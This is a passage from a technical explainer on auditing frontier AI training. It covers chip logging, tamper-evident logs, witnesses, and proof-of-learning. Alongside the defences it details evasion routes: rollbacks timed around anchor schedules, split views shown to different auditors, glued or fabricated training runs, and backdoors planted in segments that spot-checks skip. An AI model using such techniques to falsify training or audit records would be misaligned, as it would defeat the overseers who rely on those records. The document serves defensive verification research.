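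Inspectors would need to examine only a sample of the chips. Shavit calculates that, for an owner of 100,000 chips, about 770 inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching a forbidden run of $10^{25}$ operations within 30 days of its end. For a run about 13 times larger, 60 a year would be enough, because more of the chips would hold evidence of it.

The proposal has several unsolved problems. Different training programs store the weights in different places, so the firmware needs a way to find them. The same chips also do other work, such as climate modeling, and no simple test distinguishes that from training. If the manufacturer had ever signed firmware without the logging feature, the chip would also have to prevent another kind of rollback, in which someone reinstalls that version.

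As of 2026, the idea is still a proposal. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates this class of mechanism as requiring research and development. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight sets of policy proposals for international agreements, four of which include on-chip verification. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) lists enclaves on AI chips, components that monitor memory traffic, and tamper-proof enclosures as proposed solutions.

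The Chip Security Act, which US lawmakers were negotiating in November 2026, would require a way to verify where exported chips are, in order to prevent smuggling. It wouldn't require the chips to log weights. Even the feasibility of location tracking is disputed. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the semiconductor industry's association called it "potentially infeasible", while a congressman said Nvidia had privately told him it could be done. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill's inspections are only "periodic", which would let owners move evidence before the inspectors arrive. Shavit's scheme depends on choosing chips at random to prevent the same kind of evasion.

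### Who owns the hardware

A counter protects much better against a process that takes over the developer's systems than against the developer. Such a process may control the operating system, the disks and the backups, and it can crash the machine at any time. But it can't lower the counter or extract the enclave's key by ordinary means, so the entries from before the takeover stay protected.

The developer can buy a second machine on the first day and keep a second log there, with its own counter and valid seals. An auditor can guard against this by registering one enclave's public key and one counter before training starts, then rejecting any others. But registration doesn't stop the developer from opening the case and tampering with the hardware. Shavit acknowledges that someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat both its attestation and its firmware checks.

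The designers of the enclave systems mostly don't try to defend against physical attacks. Parno and colleagues assume that nobody launches sophisticated hardware attacks, and Chu and colleagues assume something similar. Angel and colleagues say that current enclaves from Intel, AMD and Amazon can't protect against someone with physical access, because the manufacturers gave up some memory protection for speed. They argue that a rollback system needn't do better, since customers who run programs in a cloud provider's enclaves have already accepted that risk.

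That argument makes sense for a company renting computers from a cloud provider that has little interest in attacking its customer. It is much weaker for an audit, where the party under suspicion has physical access to the machine. A developer might have the machine to itself for months, with a large budget and a strong reason to alter the record.

Researchers published physical attacks on enclaves in 2025 and 2026, so this concern is not just theoretical. In general, an attacker who extracts a chip's attestation key can sign statements on behalf of an enclave that doesn't exist, and can report any root and counter value regardless of what the real counter holds. A software update can't easily make up for a protection that the hardware lacks. Auditors should therefore treat a seal from a machine in the developer's building as good evidence that a remote intruder didn't tamper with the record,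 but as weak evidence that the developer didn't, unless someone has guarded or inspected the machine.

Shavit suggests tamper-evident packaging and physical inspections, because most hardware attacks damage the chip in ways that are hard to hide. Other researchers try to avoid relying on the developer's chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a later version of the paper on cluster traffic, proposes a device that taps the network cables and records the traffic for later checks. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a related design that depends on repeating computations, cross-checking the results and physically monitoring the equipment.

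Dividing ownership of the counters would be simpler. *ROTE* fails if the writer can reset the whole group, and a developer that owns every machine can do that. If the developer controls $f$ machines and every machine is always reachable, the formula for the group's size requires only one more machine, outside the developer's control. Every update has to wait for that machine's reply.

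## Giving the root to outside witnesses and public ledgers

The writer can't roll back a root in an auditor's own files, but it can give a second auditor a different root. In the example run, a regulator might hold R8, whose log contains the failed safety test. The writer also keeps the other version of the log, in which e5′ records a pass and the root is R8′, and shows that version to an investor. As training continues, the writer extends both logs and provides valid signatures and consistency proofs for each. Neither auditor sees a check fail, because each compares new roots only with the old ones it received itself.

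A split view occurs when a log's operator gives two auditors different roots for the same log. In a 2021 draft of their specification, Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that users have to trust each certificate log because it could present a split view. The auditors can detect a split view only if some information about one auditor's root reaches the other.

### What a witness does

A witness is an independent party that signs a log's new root only if the root extends the last one it saw. The *Transparency Log Witness Protocol*, an open specification, sets out the exchange. Suppose a witness last signed R5, and the log now has eight entries:

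1. The writer sends the witness the old size (5), a consistency proof from 5 to 8, and the signed root R8.
2. The witness checks the writer's signature against the public key it has on file for this log.
3. It checks that 5 really is the size of the last root it signed. If not, it refuses and replies with the correct size.
4. It checks the consistency proof. If the old and new sizes are equal, it checks that the two roots are identical.
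5. It saves R8 in place of R5, and only then returns its own signature on R8 (a cosignature), which includes the time.

If the writer now rolls back the log and asks for a cosignature on R10′, it must give 8 as the old size, and no valid proof connects R8 to R10′. A valid proof from R5 exists, but the witness rejects it at step 3.

The witness has to carry out steps 3 and 5 as a single operation. Otherwise, two requests that arrive together could roll back its saved state. It might check requests for sizes 8 and 10, save the 10, and then overwrite it with the 8.

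A witness stores only one root per log and never reads the entries, so it takes few resources to run, but it will also sign the root of a log that contains a false test score. Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver* adds three witnesses to a small public directory of encryption keys and reports that they delay each new root by less than a second.

One cosignature doesn't reveal much about a log's past. Niels points out on the Sigsum log project's mailing list that the cosignature might be the first the witness ever gave. Two cosignatures from the same witness show that everything in the smaller version of the log is still in the larger one. An auditor who joins late in a run should therefore ask for an early cosignature as well as a recent one.

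Cosignatures include times, so they can also show that a root is recent. Valsorda's first version of the directory didn't check these times, so its operator could have hidden new entries by presenting an old signed root. Adding the check fixed the problem in about 15 lines of code. Once the witnesses have signed R8, they will no longer sign R5, so the writer can't get a recent cosignature for the shorter log. For this to work, the writer has to request new cosignatures even when the log hasn't changed, which Valsorda's directory does once a day.

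### How many witnesses a split view takes

A witness may collude with the writer, so an auditor should require cosignatures from several. Suppose there are $n$ witnesses and every auditor requires $k$ cosignatures. To get two conflicting roots accepted, the writer needs $k$ cosignatures on each, or $2k$ in total. An honest witness signs at most one of the two roots. If all the witnesses were honest, the writer could therefore collect at most $n$ cosignatures. Each dishonest witness can supply one extra, so the writer needs at least

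$$2k - n$$

dishonest witnesses. With five witnesses, the choice of $k$ makes a large difference:

| Cosignatures required (of 5) | Dishonest witnesses needed for a split view | Witnesses that can be offline |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 |

A training log can usually wait an hour for a witness to come back online, whereas a website may need a cosignature within seconds. This favors a high $k$ for training logs. But requiring all five witnesses would be risky because any one of them, such as one owned by a rival, could then block the log by refusing to sign.

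Valsorda's directory requires cosignatures from two of three witnesses, so one dishonest witness is enough for a split view. The witnesses belong to Google, the VPN company Mullvad and Valsorda's own organization, Geomys, which also runs the directory. A dishonest Geomys could sign two versions of the directory and get Google to cosign one and Mullvad the other. This hardly matters for a demonstration, but the auditors of a training run should not count cosignatures from the developer's own witnesses.

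An honest witness that loses its record of the last root it signed is as harmful as a dishonest one. If its operator restores it from an old backup, it will sign a log that doesn't extend that root. Google warns that it may reset its development witnesses at any time without notice.

### Auditors who trust different witnesses

The formula assumes that all auditors use the same witnesses and the same $k$. If one auditor requires $k_1$ cosignatures and another $k_2$, a split view between them takes at least $k_1 + k_2 - n$ dishonest witnesses. In Valsorda's example, a log's ordinary users require 3 cosignatures out of 10, so the monitors, who read the whole log looking for false entries, must require 8. If they required only 7, the writer could have three honest witnesses sign one version and the remaining seven sign another. The *Transparency Log Witness Protocol* does not yet specify how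 monitors should obtain the extra cosignatures.

If two auditors trust entirely different witnesses, cosignatures give no protection against a split view between them. Niels notes that the writer could show each group of witnesses a completely different log, and nobody would notice. This could easily happen under a treaty in which each state chose its own witnesses. Suppose each state has a list of five and requires four cosignatures. The protection then depends on how many witnesses appear on both lists:

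| Witnesses on both lists | Dishonest witnesses needed for a split view |
|---|---|
| 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 |
| 2 or fewer | 0 |

If the states share three witnesses, each has two more of its own, so the writer needs two of the shared witnesses to sign each version. Two versions therefore need four cosignatures from three shared witnesses, so at least one witness has to sign both. If the states share only two witnesses, each witness can honestly sign a different version. States that distrust each other would therefore have to agree on at least three shared witnesses, and preferably more.

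Niels also suggests making the writer commit to a root before it learns which witness is asking, which would make it harder to show different roots to two groups of witnesses. The *Transparency Log Witness Protocol* doesn't work this way, because the writer contacts each witness itself.

### Public witnesses in 2026

The Witness Network, which Valsorda used, collects public witnesses and keeps an open list of logs for them to follow. Adding a log takes a short request, so a developer could register two logs for the same run, and honest witnesses would cosign both. The auditors therefore have to agree on one log's public key before training starts.

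Many of these witnesses are still trial versions. Google's TrustFabric team offers development and staging witnesses and is preparing one for production. IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* lists a testing witness and a staging witness, but the company's production witness is under construction and has no launch date. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* warns users to expect bugs and says nobody will be paged if the witness goes down.

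Witnesses have enough capacity for training logs. IPng Networks has tested its staging witness at 600 requests per second with 50,000 logs, and a training log would send a request only every few minutes.

There are also fewer independent operators than witnesses. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* describes 15 small dedicated computers that volunteers around the world keep running. Google's team operates the whole network, and the article calls for more independent organizations. A single organization could be enough to create a split view even if an auditor required cosignatures from 12 of the 15 devices, a threshold that would take nine dishonest witnesses to defeat if each had a separate operator. For a run that matters to several governments, it would be safer for each government and a few independent bodies to run their own witnesses, using the open-source software.

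### Comparing roots by gossip

Auditors can also compare roots directly, a practice called gossip. As with the rollback, two different signed roots for the same number of entries prove that the writer signed conflicting versions of the log. If the roots cover different numbers of entries, the auditors need a consistency proof from the writer, who might refuse to send one.

An auditor who has the leaf hashes can check a root without the writer's help. In 2020, Ayer reported that a log run by TrustAsia had signed a root for 228,935 entries that didn't match the entries it had previously served. Ayer knew what the root should have been at that size. For a training log with 10,000 entries, the leaf hashes would take up only 320 kilobytes, so every auditor could keep them all.

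Gossip about roots can expose a dishonest log operator without showing what it lied about. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (Treitz, 2026) examines this problem with Tamarin, a program that searches a model of a protocol for attacks while assuming that the cryptography is unbreakable. The paper tests whether the evidence left by a false certificate identifies everyone responsible and nobody innocent.

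Ordinary Certificate Transparency can identify a company that wrongly issued a certificate only if the log operators are honest. If users send the roots they see to a trusted monitor, the monitor can also identify a log operator that shows conflicting versions of the log. But it can't tell whether the company wrongly issued the certificate, because it never receives the certificate. Chrome has some users send the certificate along with the log's signed promise to include it, which lets the monitor identify both dishonest log operators and companies that wrongly issue certificates.

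Similarly, auditors who exchange R8 and R8′ learn that the developer deceived one of them, but not that the difference is a failed safety test. To learn that, they must also exchange the entries and their inclusion proofs. Confidentiality agreements should therefore let auditors share entries with each other once their roots conflict.

Chrome sends only a random sample of certificates. If each recipient of a false record forwards it with probability $p$, and $m$ people receive it, the chance that at least one copy reaches the monitor is $1-(1-p)^m$. If $p$ is 10%, a developer that sent a false test record to 30 customers would have a 96% chance of exposure, but one that sent it only to a regulator would have a 10% chance. Sampling is therefore more likely to catch a lie told to many people than one told only to an important auditor.

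The monitor also has to act on what it receives. Treitz finds that a dishonest monitor can ignore a false certificate, and that nobody can prove the monitor received it. A signed receipt would provide that proof, and an auditor who reports a conflict to a regulator could ask for one too.

### Fortress

*Fortress* (Kucherenko, Chase and Ghosh, October 2026) says that gossip has several practical problems. The participants need a way to communicate outside the server's control, detection depends on who happens to talk to whom, and the messages may reveal who knows whom. The paper's system instead uses people's existing contacts, such as those in a messaging app.

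In each round, the server sends every user data that should be the same for everyone, such as a log's root. Each user signs the data they received, and the server passes the signed copy to that user's contacts and their contacts' contacts. The server can't forge the signatures, so it can't easily hide that it sent different data to different users.

When a user loses a phone and needs a new signing key, the server could announce a false key in the user's name. *Fortress* has two defenses against this. The user checks the current state with a contact through another channel, for instance by scanning a code in person. The other contacts accept the new key only after a majority of the user's contacts have confirmed it.

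Kucherenko and colleagues prove that either all uncompromised users end up with the same data, or at least one of them can publicly prove that the server misbehaved. The proof assumes that every user is always online, that the network of contacts never changes, that everyone starts with the right keys, and that an attacker compromises at most one person in each neighborhood of contacts. They say the protocol isn't ready to deploy.

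A training run with a dozen auditors probably doesn't need anything so elaborate, because the auditors can compare roots by phone. But if they communicated only through the developer's website, the developer could alter the roots they sent each other, unless they signed their messages with keys they had exchanged elsewhere.

### Timestamps, newspapers and blockchains

A timestamping service signs a root with the current time, which proves that the root existed by then. A writer that replaces the failed test on Friday can't get a timestamp from Tuesday for the new root. But the service doesn't compare roots, so it will stamp both R8 and R8′. A developer that was dishonest from the start could have several versions stamped on the same day and choose between them later.

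Publishing a root in a newspaper gives every reader the same root. A developer could still print a different one in another newspaper, so auditors have to agree in advance which newspaper to check. They would also have to wait for the next edition to see a new root.

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together, with each block containing a hash of the one before. It shows the order in which a developer posted its roots, and the developer can't remove any of them. An ordinary posting doesn't prove that R10′ extends R8, but an auditor who reads all the developer's postings can see both roots and ask for the missing consistency proof. The auditors have to agree beforehand on the one account the developer will post from, and each has to read the ledger from a source the developer doesn't control.

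| Method | What it proves | Whom the auditor has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Witnesses | A single growing history, and how recent it is | Enough of the witnesses, by the formula above |
| Gossip | That the auditors who compared roots have the same history | The other auditors and their means of communication |
| Timestamping service | That a root existed by a certain time | The service's clock and signing key |
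| Newspaper | That a root existed by a certain date, and that all readers saw the same one | The publisher |
| Blockchain | When and in what order the developer posted its roots | Most of the ledger's operators, and the auditor's source for reading it |

Witnesses suit a training log best because they check consistency before a root is published, while the other methods leave that check to the auditor. A blockchain would be a useful addition where two states can't agree on enough common witnesses.

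### The exposure window

An anchor is a copy of a root kept where the writer can't change it, whether with a witness, in a newspaper or on a blockchain. Entries added since the last anchor are still exposed to a rollback.

Suppose the writer anchors a root every $T$ hours and, at a random moment, rolls back the last $d$ hours of the log. The rollback escapes detection if the last anchor is more than $d$ hours old, because no anchored root then covers the discarded entries. The time since the last anchor is equally likely to be anything from 0 to $T$, so

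$$P(\text{escape}) = 1 - \frac{d}{T} \quad \text{for } d < T,$$

and a rollback of $T$ hours or more never escapes. With one anchor a day, a rollback of 6 hours has a 75% chance of escaping, and one of 18 hours has a 25% chance.

A writer that knows the anchoring schedule can time any rollback shorter than $T$ so that it is certain to escape detection. If the anchors come at midnight, the writer can run the safety test at one in the morning and has until the next midnight to discard the result. The writer knows the schedule in nearly every scheme with regular anchors, because it usually submits them itself.

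The auditor could instead request roots at random times, on average every $T$ hours. The chance that no request arrives in the $d$ hours after the test is then $e^{-d/T}$, which is 78% for $d = 6$ and $T = 24$. A writer that sees a request arrive can still cancel the rollback, so the auditor might never catch one, but the failed test would then stay in the log.

Anchoring more often helps more than randomness. Since witnesses can respond within a second, the writer can get a cosignature for every entry. An intruder then couldn't remove anything already logged, and a dishonest developer could hide a failed test only by never logging it.

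### Logs that Chrome removed

Auditors can miss a bad root if it is public only briefly. When Venafi's certificate log was restored from an old backup in 2017, a conflicting root was online for about two minutes. In the discussion of Ayer's report, a Google engineer who helped run two monitors wrote that both had missed it because they checked the log just before and just after. A monitor that checks once an hour has about a 3% chance of seeing a root that is online for two minutes.

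Ayer argued that Venafi's mistake looked no different from malice, and that a malicious log operator could also blame a technical fault if caught. Some monitors had received the bad version without checking it against earlier roots, and had not detected that they were missing four certificates.

Two weeks later, the same log restarted with an empty database and published a root over zero entries. The next day, Sleevi (2017) announced in *Upcoming Log Removal* that Chrome would drop the log from 28 March because it had presented two conflicting views. A year earlier, Chrome had dropped a log run by Izenpe after Izenpe reused the log's signing key for a test log (Sleevi, 2016, *Upcoming CT Log Removal*).

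Witnesses could have prevented both of Venafi's errors. If the log had needed cosignatures before publishing a root, a witness that had signed the earlier, larger root would have refused to sign the smaller one. Its reply would have included the correct size, so Venafi would have learned at once that its log was six entries short.

Witnesses can't prevent every failure. IPng Networks retired one of its logs in September 2025 after a software bug put incorrect data into the tree at two entries (van Pelt, 2025, *Retire halloumi2026h2*). A witness would have signed that tree because it never reads the entries.

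Ayer counted 23 log failures, 16 of them fatal. A common cause was software that accepted a certificate before adding it to the tree, then sometimes failed to add it. Ayer recommends that a log give no receipt until it has signed and stored a new root. Likewise, a training program should not treat a test as logged until the witnesses have signed a root that covers it.

Retiring a log is easier on the web, where websites can switch to another one. A training run may have only one log, so auditors who reject it lose the record of the whole run. It would be better to open a new log whose first entry contains the last root that everyone accepted, the conflicting roots and an explanation.

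### What model-signing and tracing systems claim

In April 2025, Google announced the first stable version of a library for signing AI models, developed with NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer. By default it uses Sigstore, a set of tools that records signatures in a public log. According to the announcement, this "ensures that split-view attacks are not possible", so every user gets exactly the same model.

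A public log doesn't rule out split views by itself. Without witnesses or gossip to link what users and monitors see, the log's operator could show each group a different version. Valsorda calls a log without such protection "just a complicated signature algorithm". Transparency.dev lists Sigstore's log among those that an early witness network followed, but this protects users only if their software requires the witnesses' cosignatures.

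Even if the log's operator is honest, a developer could sign two different models under one name and give them to different customers. Both signatures would be in the log, and both customers' checks would succeed. Someone would have to search the log for the developer's signatures to discover the second model.

Google's announcement also assumes that nobody has compromised the training infrastructure. A signature made when training ends shows which model the developer released, but it doesn't protect the record of how the developer trained it. The announcement says that extending the approach to datasets and evaluation results is a future goal.

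FG-Trac, the system described in *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (January 2026), logs what happens to each training example, including when the training program used it and an estimate of how it influenced the model's predictions. FG-Trac then computes a Merkle root over the records and posts the root to a blockchain, which the paper compares to a public notary. The developer keeps the records.

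Logging increased the training time of a small image classifier by less than 2%. For two models that diagnose conditions from brain scans, logging made each pass through the data take between 2.5 and 2.9 times as long. The image classifier's records took up about 1.2 gigabytes for 100 passes over 60,000 images, or roughly 200 bytes per image per pass. At that rate, records for a billion documents used once each would take up about 200 gigabytes, far less than a single large checkpoint.

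The recomputed roots matched the blockchain in every test. Nobody had tampered with the records, so this shows only that the program worked as intended. The timing of the anchors is a bigger concern. According to the paper, FG-Trac posts roots periodically, but its step-by-step procedure posts the root after the training loop has finished. A run that followed that procedure would have an exposure window as long as the run, and the developer could rewrite any record before the first root was posted.

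The FG-Trac paper acknowledges that the system also doesn't protect against an operator that bypasses or suppresses logging before the root is released. (*SciCheck* and *OVIG* address part of this problem by re-executing some of the training.) FG-Trac is therefore more useful against later changes by an intruder than against a developer that was dishonest from the start.

### What a published root reveals

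Publishing a root on a public ledger doesn't reveal the weights, the data or the test results. An outsider can't use the root alone to test guesses about entries besides the checkpoints, because the root is computed partly from checkpoint hashes, which nobody can guess without the weights.

An outsider can learn a good deal from how the log grows, because a signed root includes the number of entries. Since larger clusters need to save checkpoints more often, a rival that watched the log could estimate the cluster's size. The rival could also see when training started, paused and ended, and perhaps recognize a burst of tests before a release.

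The developer could hide this pattern by publishing roots at fixed times and adding filler entries so that the log always grew at the same rate. The developer would have to be able to reveal the contents of the filler entries to an auditor, who might otherwise suspect that they concealed real events. The developer could also give its roots only to a few private witnesses, who would learn the pattern but could keep it confidential.

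The entries need more protection than the root, since auditors and perhaps others will see some of them. FG-Trac replaces each person's identity with its SHA-256 hash, so anyone who had the records and a list of likely patients could hash the list and look for matches. Valsorda rejected plain hashes of email addresses for this reason and used a function that only the holder of a secret key can compute, but whose output anyone can check.

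A developer can't withdraw a published root, even if it later loses the underlying data. Valsorda's directory saves each encryption key before adding its hash to the log, because losing the key would look the same as refusing to reveal a malicious one. A developer should likewise make a safe copy of each test record before asking the witnesses to sign. If the hash of e5 is in the log but the record is missing, an auditor can't tell whether the developer lost it or is hiding it.

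## Whether the recorded checkpoints came from the claimed training

Witnesses never read a log's entries, so they would have signed the example log even if the developer had invented checkpoint B. A developer can hash any file of the right size and log it as the result of 1,000 steps of training from A, and every inclusion and consistency proof will still succeed. An auditor who wants to know whether the training took place needs evidence from outside the log, and usually gets it by repeating some of the training.

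### Glued and fabricated runs

Suppose a developer trains one model on licensed text and secretly trains a second on pirated books for 2,000 steps, then on the licensed text for the last 1,000. It logs checkpoint A from the first run and checkpoints B and C from the second as if they all came from a single run on licensed text, although the final model was also trained on the pirated books. Choi and colleagues call this a glue-ing attack. All three checkpoints are genuine, and the only false claim is that training led from A to B.

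A fabricated run fills skipped training with copies of earlier records. In a forgery simulated by Nguyen and colleagues, the forger stops training early, copies the last genuine epoch's statistics with a little added noise, and logs the last genuine checkpoint again for every skipped step. A contractor might do this to save computing time. Under a treaty, a fabricated run could also provide an alibi, because the log would account for weeks of chip time that the developer had used to train something else.

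### Proof-of-Learning and the attacks on it

In 2021, Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed Proof-of-Learning, a method for showing who trained a model. The trainer keeps checkpoints and a record of the data used between them. A verifier reruns the training between some neighboring checkpoints and compares the results with the recorded weights. According to Choi and colleagues, the method only has to resist forgers who use less computing power than the original training did. That makes sense for ownership disputes, since someone who uses as much as the original training could simply train a model. But a developer hiding forbidden data might be willing to use more computing power than that.

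Researchers soon found ways to forge training records with little compute. A forger can choose a supposedly random starting point that is already close to the finished model. They can also construct training examples, or reorder real ones, so that each step moves the weights in a chosen direction.

In another attack, called data forging, the checkpoints are genuine but the record of the data is false. The forger draws many random batches from permitted data and keeps the one that would have changed the weights in nearly the same way as the forbidden batch. Because honest re-execution rarely gives exactly the same weights, the verifier has to tolerate small differences, and the forger hopes to stay within that tolerance. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) found in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* that the existing attacks often left errors several orders of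 magnitude larger than those of honest re-execution, so a verifier with a strict tolerance would detect them. They also conjecture, but haven't proved, that finding a different batch with exactly the same effect may be computationally infeasible, even for simple models.

### A seed that depends on the data

Choi and colleagues try to rule out constructed and reordered data by taking the choice of order away from the developer. The developer hashes every training example and computes the random seed from the hashes:

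$$s = H(H(d_1) \parallel H(d_2) \parallel \dots \parallel H(d_a) \parallel r)$$

Here $d_1$ to $d_a$ are the examples, and $r$ is a 32-bit number the developer chooses to allow several experiments on the same data. The seed determines both the initial weights and the order of the examples. A forger can't design an example to push the weights in a particular direction, because they don't know what the weights will be when that example comes up. Changing a single bit of the data gives a completely different order, so the developer can't swap in a cleaner dataset afterwards and keep the old order. In the example log, an auditor could check the seed in e1 against the data manifest in e0.

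The auditor then needs a way to tell whether the checkpoints match that order. Choi and colleagues found that language models briefly remember the text they have just seen. They measure this for an example $d$ and a checkpoint $W$ as

$$M(d, W) = \text{average loss on held-out text} - \text{loss on } d,$$

where the loss is the model's error in predicting the text. On average, $M$ is highest at the first checkpoint after the model trains on $d$, and then slowly declines.

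The experiments used a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, trained for 18,000 steps with a checkpoint every 1,000. When two runs were spliced together after the ninth checkpoint, the weights jumped unusually far at the join, and the later checkpoints showed no sign of having memorized the training text from before it. A forger can hide the jump by inserting averages of the two models as intermediate checkpoints, but these failed the memorization test because they had not been trained on the claimed data.

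The tests need only about 1% of the training data. Choi and colleagues estimate that they take 1.3% as much compute as the original training, not counting the re-execution of any suspicious segments.

The memory test can't detect extra data, because the auditor doesn't know which text to test. In the experiments, adding 5% of undisclosed computer code to one segment made the weights move further than usual, and re-execution confirmed that something was wrong. Choi and colleagues concede that a modest addition to a few segments would escape detection. This is a serious weakness, because a developer or an intruder may need only a few examples to plant a backdoor (hidden behavior that a particular input triggers). The seed also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of its own training data during training, so nobody can hash that data in advance.

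### Random spot-checks in SciCheck

Nguyen and colleagues rely mainly on re-execution. In SciCheck, the scientist divides a run into segments of 50 steps, publishes a Merkle root for each epoch, and only then learns which segments the verifier will check. The random draw of segments uses a value that didn't exist when the scientist published the root, such as the hash of the next block on a blockchain.

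For each selected segment, the verifier checks the files against the root, loads the starting checkpoint $w$, and trains for 50 steps on the listed batches. If the verifier ends at $\hat{w}$ and the scientist logged $w'$, the error is

$$e = \frac{\lVert \hat{w} - w' \rVert}{\lVert \hat{w} - w \rVert}.$$

An error of 0 is a perfect match. If the scientist skipped the segment and logged the same weights at both ends, the error is 1. The verifier rejects the run if any selected segment has an error above a tolerance. It sets this tolerance by re-executing parts of its own honest run.

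If the scientist fabricated a share $s$ of the segments, each draw has at most a $1-s$ chance of landing on a genuine one. With $k$ draws,

$$P(\text{pass}) \le (1-s)^k.$$

Nguyen and colleagues tested this with 10 draws on three small networks. They ran 45 fabricated runs per network at each severity:

| Share of run fabricated | Highest pass rate by the formula | Measured pass rate |
|---|---|---|
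| 10% | 35% | 31–49% |
| 30% | 3% | 2–4% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0% |

The 49% came from an image classifier, for which 22 of 45 forgeries passed. In 21 of those, the verifier drew no fabricated segment, mostly through bad luck. In the other, the verifier drew the segment in which the forger had stopped training. The forger had completed 35 of its 50 steps, so the error was 0.58, within the tolerance of 0.65. The formula assumes that every fabricated segment fails if the verifier draws it, but some can pass when the tolerance is loose.

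To catch 95% of runs that are 10% fabricated, a verifier needs to check $k$ segments, where $0.9^k \le 0.05$, which gives $k = 29$. This number doesn't depend on the length of the run. In a run of a million steps, 29 segments of 50 steps would be about 0.15% of the training. Catching 95% of runs that are 1% fabricated would require 299 segments.

SciCheck also has a statistical layer, which contributed much less. The verifier trains a reference model and compares its gradients (the directions in which training pushes the weights) with the statistics the scientist reports. This works against crude tampering. Reversing the sign of 30% of the gradient's entries at every step lowered one of the statistics to about 16% of its normal value, and the check rejected every such run. But fabricated runs contain copies of real statistics, and none of the detectors could tell them from honest runs much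 better than chance.

One statistical check looks for replay by comparing each step's statistics with those from exactly one epoch earlier. It never fired in the main experiment because the forgers had added noise a tenth as large as the normal variation between steps, and the check flags a step only if the difference is less than about a fiftieth of that variation. An auditor who relied on this check would catch only forgers who made exact or nearly exact copies.

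With both layers, SciCheck rejected every run with reversed gradients or corrupted data. It also rejected 4.4% of honest runs of the image classifier, but no honest runs of the other two networks. The spot-check took less than 1.5 seconds per submission, but verification as a whole took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as retraining the model, mostly because of the reference run. A reference run would be impractical for a frontier model, so a large-scale version would have to set its tolerance another way.

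### Gaps in the spot-check

The largest network in these tests had about 500,000 parameters, compared with hundreds of billions in a frontier model. Nguyen and colleagues also didn't implement the published roots. They drew the segments at the start of each run, which made no difference because their simulated forgers ignored the draws.

If SciCheck makes a fixed number of draws and reveals them epoch by epoch, the scientist knows when the last one has appeared and can safely fabricate everything after it. Nguyen and colleagues suggest selecting each segment independently with a small probability, so that the scientist can't predict future draws from past ones. For a run that is 10% fabricated, an average of 30 draws would give the same 95% detection rate as a fixed 29.

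Spot-checks are weak against someone who needs to falsify only one segment. For example, a process that took over a training run might plant a backdoor and otherwise leave the run alone. In the SciCheck tests, the chance of a particular segment being selected for checking was between 1.5% and 12%.

As described, SciCheck also doesn't require the segments to join up or to end at the submitted model. A scientist could commit to genuine segments from one run, submit the model from another, and still pass every check.

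### How parent hashes join the segments

Nguyen and colleagues point out that comparing the committed hashes would close this last gap. A log with parent hashes makes this easy. In the example run, the auditor checks that the initial weights follow from the seed in e1 and that A's entry lists them as its parent. B's entry must list A as its parent, and C's must list B. The released model must have the same hash as the weights in C's entry. The auditor can check thousands of these links almost instantly, without running any training.

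The parent hash should cover the optimizer state as well as the weights. In SciCheck, the scientist commits to both at the start of a segment but only to the weights at its end. The scientist could therefore switch to a different optimizer state between segments and so influence the next segment, even if the weights matched.

Parent hashes still allow gluing, but they force the developer to log the join as a segment of training. That segment will fail if the auditor re-executes it, but there may be only one. In a run with 8,370 checkpoints, 29 random draws would have about a 0.35% chance of including it.

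The tests by Choi and colleagues take less computation than re-execution, so an auditor can apply them to every segment and then re-execute the suspicious ones. A forger can spread the join over many segments to avoid a visible jump, but this makes each random draw more likely to land on the join. If the join covers a tenth of the run, 29 draws will catch it 95% of the time. All of these tests need the checkpoint files, so the developer has to keep them until the auditor has finished.

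### Comparing gradients in OVIG

*OVIG* deals with outsourced training, in which a customer pays a provider to fine-tune a model. Like SciCheck, it re-executes random segments, but each segment's end is also the next one's start, so the provider commits to a single continuous history. The first checkpoint must match the customer's model, and the last must match the model the provider returns. The provider commits to everything before the segments are drawn.

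The main difference is how the committee compares the results. After re-executing a segment, a committee member computes the gradient at both its own weights and the provider's, using the same batch of data, and examines how the differences are distributed over the individual entries. This distribution is more likely than a single overall distance to reveal a large change to a few weights. The limits on the differences come from honest training on ten types of GPU, with a safety factor of three.

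The paper's experiments included four ways of cheating:

- dropping a tenth of each batch
- reusing an old gradient
- calculating at lower precision than promised
- altering the input data

The committee's check caught all of them on four models, the largest with 4 billion parameters. A more sophisticated attack pushed the weights toward specific wrong answers, as far as it could without failing the check. This attack never succeeded when the check was used, but without it the attack succeeded in 86% of attempts on the language model and in every attempt on two smaller models.

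The paper also tested the attack against older methods, using the same language model. The memory test from Choi and colleagues didn't reduce the attack's success rate, which fits their warning about small changes. A method that compares the model's behavior with that of honestly trained copies reduced it to 64%. Proof-of-Learning stopped the attack when the verifier re-executed one step at a time, but with segments of 2,000 steps the attack always succeeded. Against *OVIG*, the attack's success rate was still 0% at that length. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the older methods because the experiments reproduced only their tests, not the complete systems.

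The attack barely changed scores on ordinary benchmarks. In one test, the attacker changed all ten answers it targeted in an image classifier, and the model's accuracy fell from 93.14% to 93.06%.

The 0% applies only to segments that the committee re-executes. The paper estimates 14.3% extra computing for a simulated run of a million steps in which a committee of five checks 5% of the segments. With segments of 2,000 steps, the committee checks 25 of the 500, so a provider that tampers with one segment has a 95% chance of escaping detection.

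*OVIG* addresses this by making the provider pay a deposit, which it loses if caught. By the paper's formula, a 5% chance of detection requires a deposit of roughly 21 times the provider's gain from the deception, minus the fee for the job. This may be practical for a small fine-tuning contract, for which the paper calculates a deposit of about $493, but a frontier developer that stood to gain $100 million from a secret change would have to deposit about $2 billion. The paper also doesn't cover attacks on the optimizer state.

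### Why re-execution gives slightly different weights

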